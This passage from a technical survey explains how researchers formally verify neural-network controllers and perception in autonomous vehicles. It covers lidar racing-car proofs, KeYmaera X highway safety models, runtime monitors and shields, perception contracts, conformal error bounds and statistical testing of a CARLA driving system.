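The cruise controller received speeds and distances directly. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) examines a setup closer to real perception, a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers using raw lidar measurements. The car drives along a corridor and around a right-angled turn at up to about 2.4 metres per second. It starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre range across the corridor and must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds.

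The verifier needs a model of what the lidar would measure from each position. For a corridor, this is simple geometry, because each ray stops at the first wall it hits. But when the car's position is uncertain, a ray may be able to hit either of two walls. The verifier then has to follow both possibilities, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Rays almost parallel to a wall are also a problem, because a small turn of the car can change their length a lot. If the wall is 1 metre away, turning the car by 1 degree changes the length of a ray perpendicular to the wall by less than a millimetre, but can change the length of a ray 75 degrees from perpendicular by 27 centimetres.

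Ivanov and colleagues kept the sets small by dividing the starting range into slices between 1 and 5 millimetres wide and verifying each slice separately. With 21 rays, their tool, Verisig, proved 7 of 12 networks safe, ran out of time on 4 and crashed on 1. With 41 rays, it finished 98 of the 100 slices for one small network after more than 300 hours of computing, and the other two were still running after 24 hours each. It failed with 61 rays, far fewer than the 1,081 in a typical scan. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the verification time, so a faster network verifier would have helped little.

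They then tested all 12 of the 21-ray networks in a real corridor with the same dimensions, ten times each. Shiny surfaces can reflect a lidar ray away, which makes it look as if nothing is there, so they ran the tests with most of these surfaces covered and again with them exposed. The table divides the runs by whether Verisig had proved the network safe.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
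|---|---|---|
| Proved safe (7) | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Not proved safe (5) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

When the surfaces were covered, most runs were safe, and networks without a proof did just as well as those with one, although Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in those runs. With the surfaces exposed, the training method mattered far more. Networks trained with the TD3 algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with another algorithm, DDPG, in 22 of 60. Two of the DDPG networks had been proved safe, yet they completed 0 and 2 of their ten runs each without hitting a wall.

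The proofs were still correct for a corridor without reflections. The difficulty of proving a network safe also gave some indication, though not a reliable one, of how safely it would drive the car. Verisig proved five TD3 networks safe using slices of 5 millimetres, and each was safe in nine of its ten runs with the surfaces exposed. The two DDPG networks needed slices of 2 millimetres, which suggests that small changes in their inputs had larger effects. However, two of the networks that Verisig never verified were safe in eight runs out of ten.

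Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, later added reflections to the model. They trained a network on real scans to predict which rays would be reflected, and set those rays to the maximum range. They also gave the car a second network to repair the damaged scans, and verified that the car drove safely with this predicted noise. They still used only 21 rays. The proof also assumes that the predictions are right, and Waite and colleagues leave it to future work to include a bound on the prediction error.

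### Reachability in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) documents the latest annual comparison of tools for verifying neural controllers in a closed loop. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 problems. The problems do not include the racing car, but one is a cruise controller with the same drag term and a network of the same size as in the 2020 study. All four tools proved the cruise controller safe, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

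The scenario is much easier than the earlier one, though. The car in front brakes at a commanded 2 m/s² instead of 5, starts 79 to 100 metres ahead, and is initially faster than the car behind. Even if the car behind held its speed, the gap after five seconds would be about 67 metres, more than the required 52 or so. The proof rules out the network accelerating into the car in front, but it doesn't show that the network can handle hard braking.

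Three of the tools also proved that a simplified car reaches a target area within ten seconds, from a starting area just 0.05 units across. Other problems show what limits current tools:

- In spacecraft docking, simulated runs looked stable, but the set computed by CORA grew so quickly that it proved nothing. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds.
- In balancing a pole on a cart, the network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which makes 500 decisions. Only CORA found a proof, for a starting set reduced to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent decisions add to the over-approximation.
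- In steering a robot around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with standard training and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single points. JuliaReach could verify only the second kind.

The pole is the most worrying of these for driving, because a car that receives ten commands a second reaches 500 decisions in 50 seconds.

The networks have at most a thousand units and 12 inputs, making them far smaller than some networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. Progress is also slow. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though some tools had become faster.

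Modelling choices can change the result here too. Three tools modelled the network's command as fixed between decisions, as the benchmarks specify, and proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement. In Immrax, which can only model a network that acts continuously, the same controller failed. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

### Invariants and differential dynamic logic

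All these results cover only a few seconds, but the lane example shows how a proof can go further. After one step, the straight-line bounds place the car within 0.12 metres of the centre, which is inside the original range of 0.2 metres. The same calculation applies from there, so the 0.2-metre limit is an invariant, meaning that it holds at every step, however long the car drives.

KeYmaera X uses differential dynamic logic to state and check results like this. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces the logic with a deliberately unrealistic car that moves along a line and can change its velocity instantly. Its position p must stay positive, as if there were a wall at 0. The controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds, and a negative v moves the car towards the wall.

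They describe one cycle as two small programs:

control: v := \*; ?(p + Tv > 0)

motion: t := 0; p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T

In the first, v := \* chooses any velocity at all, and the question mark discards choices that fail the test. Only velocities that would leave the car short of the wall after T seconds remain. In the second, the position changes at rate v while a clock t runs for at most T seconds. The safety claim is

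T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(control; motion)\*] p > 0

The star outside the brackets means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that a car starting short of the wall stays short of it, however many cycles it completes.

If the car is 10 metres from the wall and T is half a second, it may approach at any speed below 20 metres per second. At 16 metres per second it would be 2 metres away when the half-second ends, and would then have to stay below 4 metres per second.

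The proof uses the invariant p > 0, which holds at the start. During a cycle, the car stays between p and p + Tv, and both are positive, so the invariant still holds at the end. The same reasoning applies to the next cycle. The proof holds for every controller that picks permitted velocities.

Like the parked car, a controller that always chooses v = 0 satisfies the formula. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) explains that the logic has a separate operator for progress, which states that at least one possible run reaches a goal.

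### Connecting the proof to a network

A neural network doesn't look anything like the control program above. A method called ModelPlex connects the two by turning the program into a formula about values before and after a decision. For the car on the line, the formula is

p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0

where the plus sign marks a value after the decision. The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a permitted velocity and reset the clock. Any controller whose decisions all satisfy this formula has the guarantee, whatever is inside it.

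Prebet and colleagues describe three ways to use the formula. One is a monitor, which tests each decision as the car drives and replaces any that fails with a safe fallback, such as braking. Their monitor follows the VeriPhy approach. Another is a shield, which limits the network to actions the formula permits. If the network ranks accelerating highest but the formula forbids it, the shield selects the permitted action that the network ranks next. Their shield uses Justified Speculative Control. The monitor and the shield both treat the network as a black box.

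The third way, called VerSAILLE, is to prove before the car drives that the network never needs correcting. If the network computes the velocity f(p), the property to prove is

for every p > 0: p + T·f(p) > 0

This is a property of a single network. The invariant supplies the set of inputs that the verifier must cover, so the verifier never has to follow the car over time. With T at half a second, a network that computes f(p) = −1.5p passes, because p − 0.75p is positive. A network that computes f(p) = −3p fails, because it would drive the car from 10 metres on one side of the wall to 5 metres on the other. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug dosing, notes that earlier work with VerSAILLE demonstrated this approach on aircraft collision avoidance.

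### The highway model

Prebet and colleagues applied these methods to a highway-driving challenge posed for the ABZ 2025 conference. Their model has two cars in a single straight lane. The other car may accelerate or brake at any moment, within fixed limits. The controlled car decides at least once every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals. Its braking may vary as long as it can always reach a guaranteed minimum.

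The safety rule uses the minimum distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety plus the length of a car, with T as the reaction time and the acceleration the car chooses in place of the maximum. Write v for the speed of the controlled car, v_f for the speed of the car in front, b for the guaranteed braking, B for the hardest braking of the car in front, and L for the length of a car. The positions are single points, so the distance d between them must stay at least L. A car that is still moving after T seconds may choose acceleration a only if

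d > L + vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the controlled car brakes at b or harder straight away, the condition is

d > L + v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The following distances are required for two 5-metre cars, both travelling at 20 metres per second, with a decision every second and the braking figures used earlier for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (b = 4 and B = 8 m/s²).

| Action | Distance required (m) |
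|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 30 |
| Hold speed | 50 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 61.5 |

At 55 metres behind the car in front, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate at 2 m/s². At 40 metres it must slow down. At 30 metres or less, nothing the car does is certain to prevent a collision if the one in front brakes as hard as it can, so the proof excludes these starting positions.

The invariant is essentially the braking condition. Every permitted action keeps braking available as a safe option until the next decision, and braking preserves the condition. Prebet and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X, along with a mirror-image rule for a car approaching from behind. Checking each of the two main theorems took about 15 seconds. The theorems hold for any values of the limits in the model, so the same proofs still apply when the values are changed to reflect a slower reaction or weaker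 brakes.

The network scores three actions (brake, idle and accelerate) instead of choosing an acceleration directly, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues therefore also proved that a controller of this kind, restricted by the same rule, takes only actions that the general model allows. They then simplified the formula for checking the network. In the simplified formula, braking passes in every state that satisfies the invariant, and idling or accelerating passes only if the distance is large enough. The formula contains squared speeds, which most network verifiers can't handle, so they used their own tool, NCubeV.

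### What the verifier found

Prebet and colleagues trained a network in highway-env, the simulator that came with the challenge, and checked it with two cars on the road. NCubeV took 3.6 hours to list all 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network broke the rule. A violation doesn't always lead to a crash, because the car in front may not brake, so they ran simulations starting from examples in these regions. With normal traffic they found 538 crashes, all of which the network's car could have avoided by braking. When the car in front made an emergency stop, they found 3,593 crashes.

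They also ran 1,000 trials from starting positions where safe driving was possible. With the car in front braking hard, the network crashed in 996 trials on its own and in none with either the monitor or the shield. The average reward, the simulator's measure of driving performance, rose from 5.44 to 16.47 with either method. The shield let the network idle in 6.3 per cent of time steps, while the monitored car never idled.

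The training explains much of this failure. The simulator controls other cars with a standard traffic model in which they rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. The network also trained with full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator starts its runs from too narrow a range of positions.

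They trained an improved network differently. In each control round, a car had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80 per cent of runs began in states that satisfied the invariant. They also made the network smaller, with two layers of 16 units, and gave the car full braking power at all times. The improved network had no crashes in 1,000 trials with the car in front braking hard.

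NCubeV still found 11,059 regions in which the improved network broke the rule.

| | First network | Improved network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 trials, car in front braking hard | 996 | 0 |
| Regions that break the rule | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to list them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Simulated crashes from those regions, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes from those regions, car in front braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

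The larger crash numbers don't mean that the improved network was worse, because NCubeV checked it with up to five cars instead of two and with different assumptions about braking. The number of regions is also a poor measure of risk, because one region may be far larger or more common on the road than another.

The trial results are consistent with the verification results. Even if 0.3 per cent of the starting positions from which the trials were drawn led to a crash, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no crashes in 1,000 trials. The trials may also have rarely or never sampled the dangerous states, whereas NCubeV searched every state covered by the specification. The verification results don't measure how often the improved network would crash.

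### When the simulator does not match the model

The written specification of the challenge defines "brake" as slowing down, unless the car has already stopped. The agents supplied with the simulator used a different set of actions, in which "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15, so the car accelerates.

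A proof that braking is safe doesn't apply to a command that sets a target speed, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own networks in a setting where each action controls the acceleration directly. They could have built a new model around the target speeds instead, but they treated the written specification as correct. They acknowledge that the choice would be harder without such a specification.

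The simulations of the improved network also differed from the proof in a subtler way. In 181 cases with normal traffic and 40 in which the car in front braked hard, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the proof had ruled out. This happened because the simulator used Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and moves a car at a constant speed during each one. A real braking car slows down within each step, so the simulator moves it slightly too far.

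Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is behind one travelling at 20, and both brake at 5 m/s². Their true stopping distances are 90 and 40 metres. With ten steps a second, the simulator gives 91.5 and 41 metres, so the final gap is half a metre too small. If the true final gap is 0.3 metres, the simulator shows a crash. With 100 steps a second, the error falls to 5 centimetres and the crash disappears. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, the false crashes during emergency stops disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's actions remained.

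Differences like these also weaken the guarantee for the shield. Justified Speculative Control normally applies the safety rule only when it has checked that the surroundings are behaving as the model assumes. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched off the shield in most situations. Prebet and colleagues replaced it with a weaker test of whether the car's state satisfies the invariant. They had to loosen this test too, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. They describe the shield and monitor as provably avoiding crashes, which is true in the model, but the evidence for the simulator is the 1,000 trials without a crash.

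The highway networks also received the positions and speeds of other cars directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate them from its sensors. If it estimated a distance of 45 metres as 55, the rule would permit an action it should forbid.

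## Guarantees that rest on measured error rates

To extend the highway proofs to a real car, engineers must account for the perception network that estimates the distance to the car ahead. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), the network, the sensors and the changing weather are difficult to model, but engineers can measure the error in the network's estimates. A proof about the car can then assume a limit on that error, though its guarantee is only as reliable as the measurement.

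### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a stated limit on how wrong a perception network may be. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a rule M that gives, for each true state x of the car and its surroundings, the set M(x) of estimates the network may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
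- Correctness: if every estimate lies in M(x), the car never leaves a given invariant set of safe states.

In the highway example, two cars travelling at 20 metres per second needed 50 metres between them before the rear car could hold its speed. If the contract allows the estimated distance to be wrong by up to 10 per cent, an estimate of 55 metres could come from a true distance of 50, so the estimate must be at least 55 metres before the controller holds the car's speed. With an allowance of 20 per cent, it must be at least 60. A looser contract is easier for the network to meet, but the car then has to slow down at larger estimated distances.

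Engineers can establish correctness with an ordinary proof about the car's motion. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that network verifiers can't check conformance, because it depends on the true state of the road. Engineers instead test conformance on labelled recordings, which are much easier to get from a simulator than on a real road.

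A single error limit for all conditions tends to be too loose in good weather or too tight in bad weather, so contracts often vary with the state. Contracts can also help set the operational design domain. Engineers start with a wide range of conditions, try to find a contract that meets both requirements, and narrow the range if they can't find one. Mitra and colleagues describe a study of automated landing that found safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle this way.

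Early work on contracts reported how often the network conformed on the test data. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) objects that this figure gives no formal bound on how often the network will conform in future.

### Working backwards from the safety requirement

Engineers can also derive the limit from the safety requirement before they have a network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues at NASA, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. Its camera network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

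They divided the positions into left, centre and right, and the headings into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. For each estimate, the controller issues a command to go straight, turn left or turn right. The software combines the models of the controller and the aircraft, allows any sequence of estimates, and finds every sequence that leads to a violation. Removing those sequences leaves the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the sequences that keep the aircraft safe.

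For example, when the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, three of the nine estimates are acceptable: right of centre and pointing right, right of centre and pointing straight, and in the centre and pointing right. The last two are wrong but harmless, like the benign misclassifications in the emergency braking example, because all three estimates make the controller turn left.

With three positions, the assumption had 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 positions, the assumption had 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model, and took 82 seconds to generate. A small assumption is useful because people can read it and test a network against it.

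However, this derivation does not show that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote a second version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, so that it can serve as a monitor while the network operates. They used the network's results on 11,108 images to calculate how often the monitor would raise an alarm. The probability of at least one alarm approached 1 on long runs, though more slowly for a more accurate network. An aircraft that stopped at every alarm would be safe in the model but would often fail to finish its trip.

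### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a set of measured errors to calculate a limit that a new error will fall within with a known probability, called the coverage. Suppose engineers measure the error in N test drives, and a further drive comes from the same source. The method assumes that the N + 1 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest.

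The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(N + 1), leaving ties aside. If it is among them, it is no larger than the k-th smallest of the measured errors, e₍ₖ₎. So

P(new error ≤ e₍ₖ₎) ≥ k/(N + 1)

To get a probability of at least 1 − α, engineers set the limit at the kth smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and N is the number of drives. With 99 drives and α = 0.05, the limit is the 95th smallest error.

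The argument works for any network, any camera and any shape of error distribution. But k can't exceed N, the number of drives, so a 95 per cent limit needs at least 19 drives, a 99.9 per cent limit needs at least 999, and a limit that fails once in a million needs at least 999,999.

The 95 per cent is also an average over all the sets of test drives the engineers might have collected. With 99 drives in a set, about one set in 20 gives a limit that covers less than roughly 91 per cent of future drives. Exchangeability fails if the measured drives took place in summer and the new one is in snow. It can also fail if the controller changes, because the car then reaches different situations.

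Successive frames from one drive are not exchangeable, since a network that misjudges one frame will probably misjudge the next. A simple remedy is to use the largest error in each drive as that drive's only measurement. Another is to set a separate error limit for each time step and divide the permitted failure probability among the steps, which requires at least 1,799 drives for 90 steps and 95 per cent coverage.

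### Error limits that depend on where the car is

If the network does badly in only a few places, a limit based on the largest error in a drive is looser than necessary everywhere else. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the car's possible states into regions and finds a limit for each. The limit for region i is based on the largest error made while the car is in that region, and it may fail with probability αᵢ. The probability that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the αᵢ, so with five regions at 1 per cent each, all the limits hold for the whole drive with probability at least 95 per cent.

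Reachability analysis then uses the limit for whichever region the car may be in. The car stays inside the computed sets as long as all the errors stay within their limits, so the probability that it stays inside is at least 95 per cent. This provides the kind of error bound that the earlier proofs with predicted lidar reflections left to future work.

Geng and colleagues compared the method with an existing one whose limits vary with time instead of state. Their first test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The second test was a simulated version of the one-tenth-scale racing car, taking a corner with 21 lidar rays. For each test, they collected 4,000 drives and kept half for testing. They used part of the other half to choose the regions and the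 rest to set the limits, because a limit set on the drives used to choose its region would lose its guarantee.

| | Limits by state | Limits by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: test drives within the limits | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.479 m² |
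| Racing car: proved distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.99 cm |
| Racing car: test drives within the limits | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 198 hours |

The method did substantially better on Mountain Car but took five times as long to compute. With three regions instead of seven, however, its sets were wider than the best sets from time-based limits. On the racing car, the improvement was about a centimetre.

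Much of the computing time for verifying the racing car came from its controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. Whenever the computed set allows either command, the verifier must follow both as separate branches. Geng and colleagues merged similar branches to limit their number. With at most 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours but could prove a distance of only 9 centimetres. Raising the limit to 100 allowed it to prove the full 20.95 centimetres, in 109 hours.

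The network was trained on images without blur and tested on blurred ones, which the paper presents as a test under distribution shift, meaning a change in the data after training. But the drives used to set the limits were blurred in the same way as the test drives, so the guarantee would not carry over to a car whose camera became more blurred after the limits were set.

A 95 per cent guarantee is also weak for a road vehicle. The racing car's proof covers five seconds, and an hour contains 720 such periods. If the car left its computed sets in one period out of 20, it would do so 36 times an hour, though it would not necessarily hit anything.

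### Acting on the riskiest state that fits the estimate

While driving, a car has only an estimate of the true state x, so it can't look up M(x). Miao and colleagues reverse the contract to find every state that could have produced the estimate. If estimates can be off by up to 10 per cent of the true distance, an estimate of 55 metres means a true distance of 50 to 61 metres. The car then acts as if it were in the riskiest of these states, here a distance of 50 metres.

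They prove that the car stays in its invariant set if the network conforms to the contract and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for the distance to the car in front but less so in general, since braking hard for a close car ahead is right but doing the same for a close car behind is wrong.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on lane keeping and cruise control in the CARLA simulator, with two widely used networks that detect vehicles and lane markings. They ran 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the networks, it was safe in the nine clear-sky scenarios but left its lane or collided in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73 per cent) safe, and trips took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with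 perfect perception.

In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the predicted set at some point. Miao and colleagues trained another network to predict this set, using 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving, instead of deriving it from a proved contract. The set contained the true state for 91.2 per cent of the test data, but the theorem assumes 100 per cent. A drive lasts for hundreds of frames, so the assumption probably failed in many of the successful drives too, without serious consequences.

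The failures also depended a lot on the steering method. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with the simplest method, 12 of 15 with the second and 6 of 15 with the third, although the perception networks were the same. This may be partly because each method takes the car into different states. An overall figure such as 91.2 per cent doesn't show which controllers the remaining errors will affect.

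### From an error table to a collision probability

A contract is all or nothing, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten frames can't satisfy one that requires every pedestrian to be detected. A proof can instead use the error rate itself. Engineers record it in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each output in each true situation. The following one is invented:

| True situation | Output "pedestrian" | Output "clear" |
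|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the crossing | 90% | 10% |
| Nobody at the crossing | 2% | 98% |

Suppose the car receives five frames while it can still stop, and brakes as soon as the classifier labels one of them "pedestrian". This process is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. With a pedestrian present, the car moves from "frame 1, not braking" to "braking" with probability 0.9 and to "frame 2, not braking" with probability 0.1. After a fifth miss it reaches "collision".

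The collision probability can be calculated by working backwards from the last frame. It is 0.1 before the last frame, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 before the fourth, and 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 before the first. If a pedestrian is present on 1 approach in 100, the overall collision probability is 1 in 10 million per approach.

The same chain gives the expected delay. If a stop for a pedestrian takes 10 seconds and a false alarm takes 4, the average delay per approach is

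0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (1 − 0.98⁵) × 4 = 0.48 seconds

Nearly four-fifths of this comes from false alarms. A designer might therefore let the car brake only after two detections in a row.

| Car brakes after | False stops on an empty crossing | Expected delay | Collisions per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 9.6% | 0.48 s | 1 in 10 million |
| Two in a row | 0.16% | 0.10 s | 1 in 7,900 |

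With the prices used earlier (2,000,000 for an accident and 0.40 for a minute), the first policy has an expected cost of about 0.20 per approach, and the second about 250.

Real models have far too many states to work through by hand. Mitra and colleagues describe how researchers combine the confusion matrix with models of the controller and the car, then check the result with a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm. Some use a separate confusion matrix for each range of distances, because detectors do worse on distant pedestrians. Another tool, Pacti, works backwards from the probability required of the whole system to the confusion matrix that perception must achieve. In the example, keeping the probability of a collision to at most one in a million when a pedestrian is present would require a miss rate of about 6 per cent or less.

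### What independence hides

Multiplying 0.1 by itself five times assumes that a miss in one frame has no bearing on the next. But misses can cluster, as with the faded stop signs. Suppose that 10 per cent of frames are still misses overall, but each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9. The probability of five misses is then

0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066

or 6.6 per cent, instead of 0.001 per cent. The confusion matrix is exactly the same in both cases. Even a probability of 0.5 that a miss repeats would give 0.6 per cent.

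Uncertainty about the miss rate affects the collision probability much less than repeated misses do. If engineers measured a miss rate of 10 per cent on 1,000 independent images, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 per cent, which would multiply the collision probability by about 2.5. The repeated misses multiply it by more than 6,000. Some researchers include confidence intervals around the entries of the table, but these account only for uncertainty in the measured rates.

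A better chain would track whether the previous frame was a miss and use rates measured on sequences of frames. One frame of history may still be too little if the cause of the misses lasts for the whole approach. Mitra and colleagues note that many of the techniques they survey treat each frame separately, and they leave sequences to future work.

### Safe-SCAD: a driver who may have to take over

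The Safe-SCAD project applied error tables to cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. According to the University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*, researchers at York, Virginia and Carnegie Mellon built a network that uses sensor readings from the driver and the car to predict how the driver will respond to such a request, and how quickly. If the driver seems too distracted, a conventional controller gives a visible, audible or physical alert.

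The controller must allow for the network being wrong. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's method, DeepDECS, in full. The method measures the network's errors during development and builds them into a Markov model. Software then searches for controllers that provably meet the requirements in that model, and keeps those that no other controller beats on every objective. For alerts, the objectives presumably include the risk of an unready driver and the nuisance of constant warnings.

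In *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving*, Calinescu explains that the car also runs verification checks on the network while it drives. The controller treats predictions that pass as more trustworthy and reacts more cautiously to the rest. Suppose a network is wrong 10 per cent of the time overall. If 80 per cent of its predictions pass the check and only 2 per cent of those are wrong, then 42 per cent of the others are wrong. A controller that receives the result of the check can rely on predictions that pass and send an alert for those that fail. With only the 10 per cent average, it would have to treat all predictions alike.

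The result was a proof of concept. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) points out that DeepDECS assumes the data represent actual operating conditions. It proposes measuring the errors again during operation and generating a new controller from them. That would help when conditions change gradually, but the car needs a way to get the correct answers before it can measure its errors.

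### QUANTIVA: testing the whole driving system

In statistical model checking, engineers run the whole system many times in randomly chosen situations and calculate a limit on its failure probability. They don't need to model the network. In *QUANTIVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues applied a version of this method to Interfuser, a driving system that ranked first on the CARLA simulator's public leaderboard.

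Each scenario, such as a car braking ahead, has up to a dozen parameters, including speeds, distances, fog and the height of the sun. For a setting θ of these parameters, the simulator gives ρ(θ), the smallest distance between Interfuser's car and any other road user. The requirement is that ρ(θ) is at least 0.2 metres. The method then has three steps:

1. Train a small network f to predict ρ(θ) from θ.
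2. Run about 1,600 new random simulations and let λ be the largest difference between f(θ) and ρ(θ) among them. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the difference exceeds λ for at most 1 per cent of settings.
3. Use a network verifier to prove that f(θ) − λ ≥ 0.2 for every setting.

If the proof succeeds, it shows with 99.9 per cent confidence that Interfuser keeps its distance in at least 99 per cent of settings. Li and colleagues repeat the steps up to six times with a better-trained f and stop at the first success. This repetition could reduce the combined confidence to about 99.4 per cent.

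If the proof fails but none of the simulations was unsafe, they report a weaker result with the same probability. If more than 1 per cent of settings were unsafe, the chance of finding none in 688 random runs would be below 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or 0.1 per cent. Simple random testing that finds no unsafe runs therefore shows, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that at least 99 per cent of settings are safe, without f, λ or a verifier. The small network adds a safety margin and an indication of which settings are likely to be unsafe.

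Li and colleagues obtained the stronger result for two of nine cases and the weaker one for three, and found unsafe runs in the other four. They then searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most dangerous settings found so far. The search found no failures in the two cases with the stronger result, after 4,590 and 6,480 runs. In one case with the weaker result, where the car follows a pedestrian, it found 6 failures in 3,150 runs. Those failures are compatible with the guarantee, which allows 1 per cent of settings to be unsafe.

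The map helped Li and colleagues find faults. Large values of λ, which meant that the small network could not predict Interfuser's behaviour, led them to runs in which the car stopped in the middle of the road. Interfuser sometimes stopped for red lights that were far away or didn't exist. Ordinary safety tests would probably overlook these faults because a stationary car rarely collides with anything. In a pedestrian-crossing scenario, the car was also more dangerous in clear daylight than in fog or darkness, possibly because it drove more cautiously in poor visibility.

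The result is limited as a guarantee about driving. In the emergency braking scenario, the car ahead travelled at only 2 to 2.5 metres per second, at most 9 km/h. The 99 per cent figure applies to settings drawn evenly from the chosen ranges, not in proportion to how often they occur on roads. Each case took 390 hours on average, nearly all of it spent on simulation. Li and colleagues say the method can't yet be used directly on real roads.

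### A certificate for expected cost

Model checkers calculate an expected cost by solving equations for every state, which is impossible when speeds and distances vary continuously. A certificate can replace that calculation. It is a function V that gives each state a number intended as an upper limit on the cost still to come.

Let c(s) ≥ 0 be the expected cost of the next step from state s, and let s′ be the state after it. Suppose that V is never negative and that in every state

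c(s) + E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s)

Then the total expected cost from the starting state s₀ is at most V(s₀). To see why, apply the condition at the start, then again to the V of the next state, and so on. After n steps,

V(s₀) ≥ E[cost of the first n steps] + E[V(sₙ)]

The last term is nonnegative, so V(s₀) is at least the expected cost of the first n steps. This holds for every n, so V(s₀) is also at least the expected cost of the whole trip.

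In a simple example, each step costs 0.1 in delay. With probability 0.001 the car crashes, which costs 1,000 and ends the trip. With probability 0.1 the trip ends safely, and otherwise it continues. The expected cost of one step is 0.1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.1, and the trip continues with probability 0.899. If V has the same value throughout the trip and is 0 once it ends, the condition is

1.1 + 0.899V ≤ V

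V = 11 passes because the left side is 10.989, and V = 10 fails because the left side is 10.09. The smallest value that passes is 1.1/0.101, or about 10.89, which is the exact expected cost.

The parked car shows why V must not be negative. It incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step forever, so its total cost is infinite. If V could be negative, a function that starts at 0 and falls by 0.1 at each step would satisfy the inequality and appear to prove that the total cost is at most 0. Requiring V to stay at or above zero rules out any such function, so a car that never arrives can't be certified.

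V can be a neural network. Engineers train it to satisfy the inequality on sample states, then use a verifier to prove the inequality for all states. If the verifier finds a state where the inequality fails, they add that state to the training data and try again. The proof doesn't depend on how V was trained, so a bad V can only make the proof fail or the limit higher than necessary. A learned cost function is much riskier because an error in it changes what the guarantee means.

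The probabilities in the inequality must be estimated from tests. If the tests show only that the crash probability is at most 0.002 per step, the proof must use 0.002, and the smallest V that satisfies the inequality rises from 10.89 to about 20.6. If perception errors tend to repeat, the state must also record whether the last frame was a miss.

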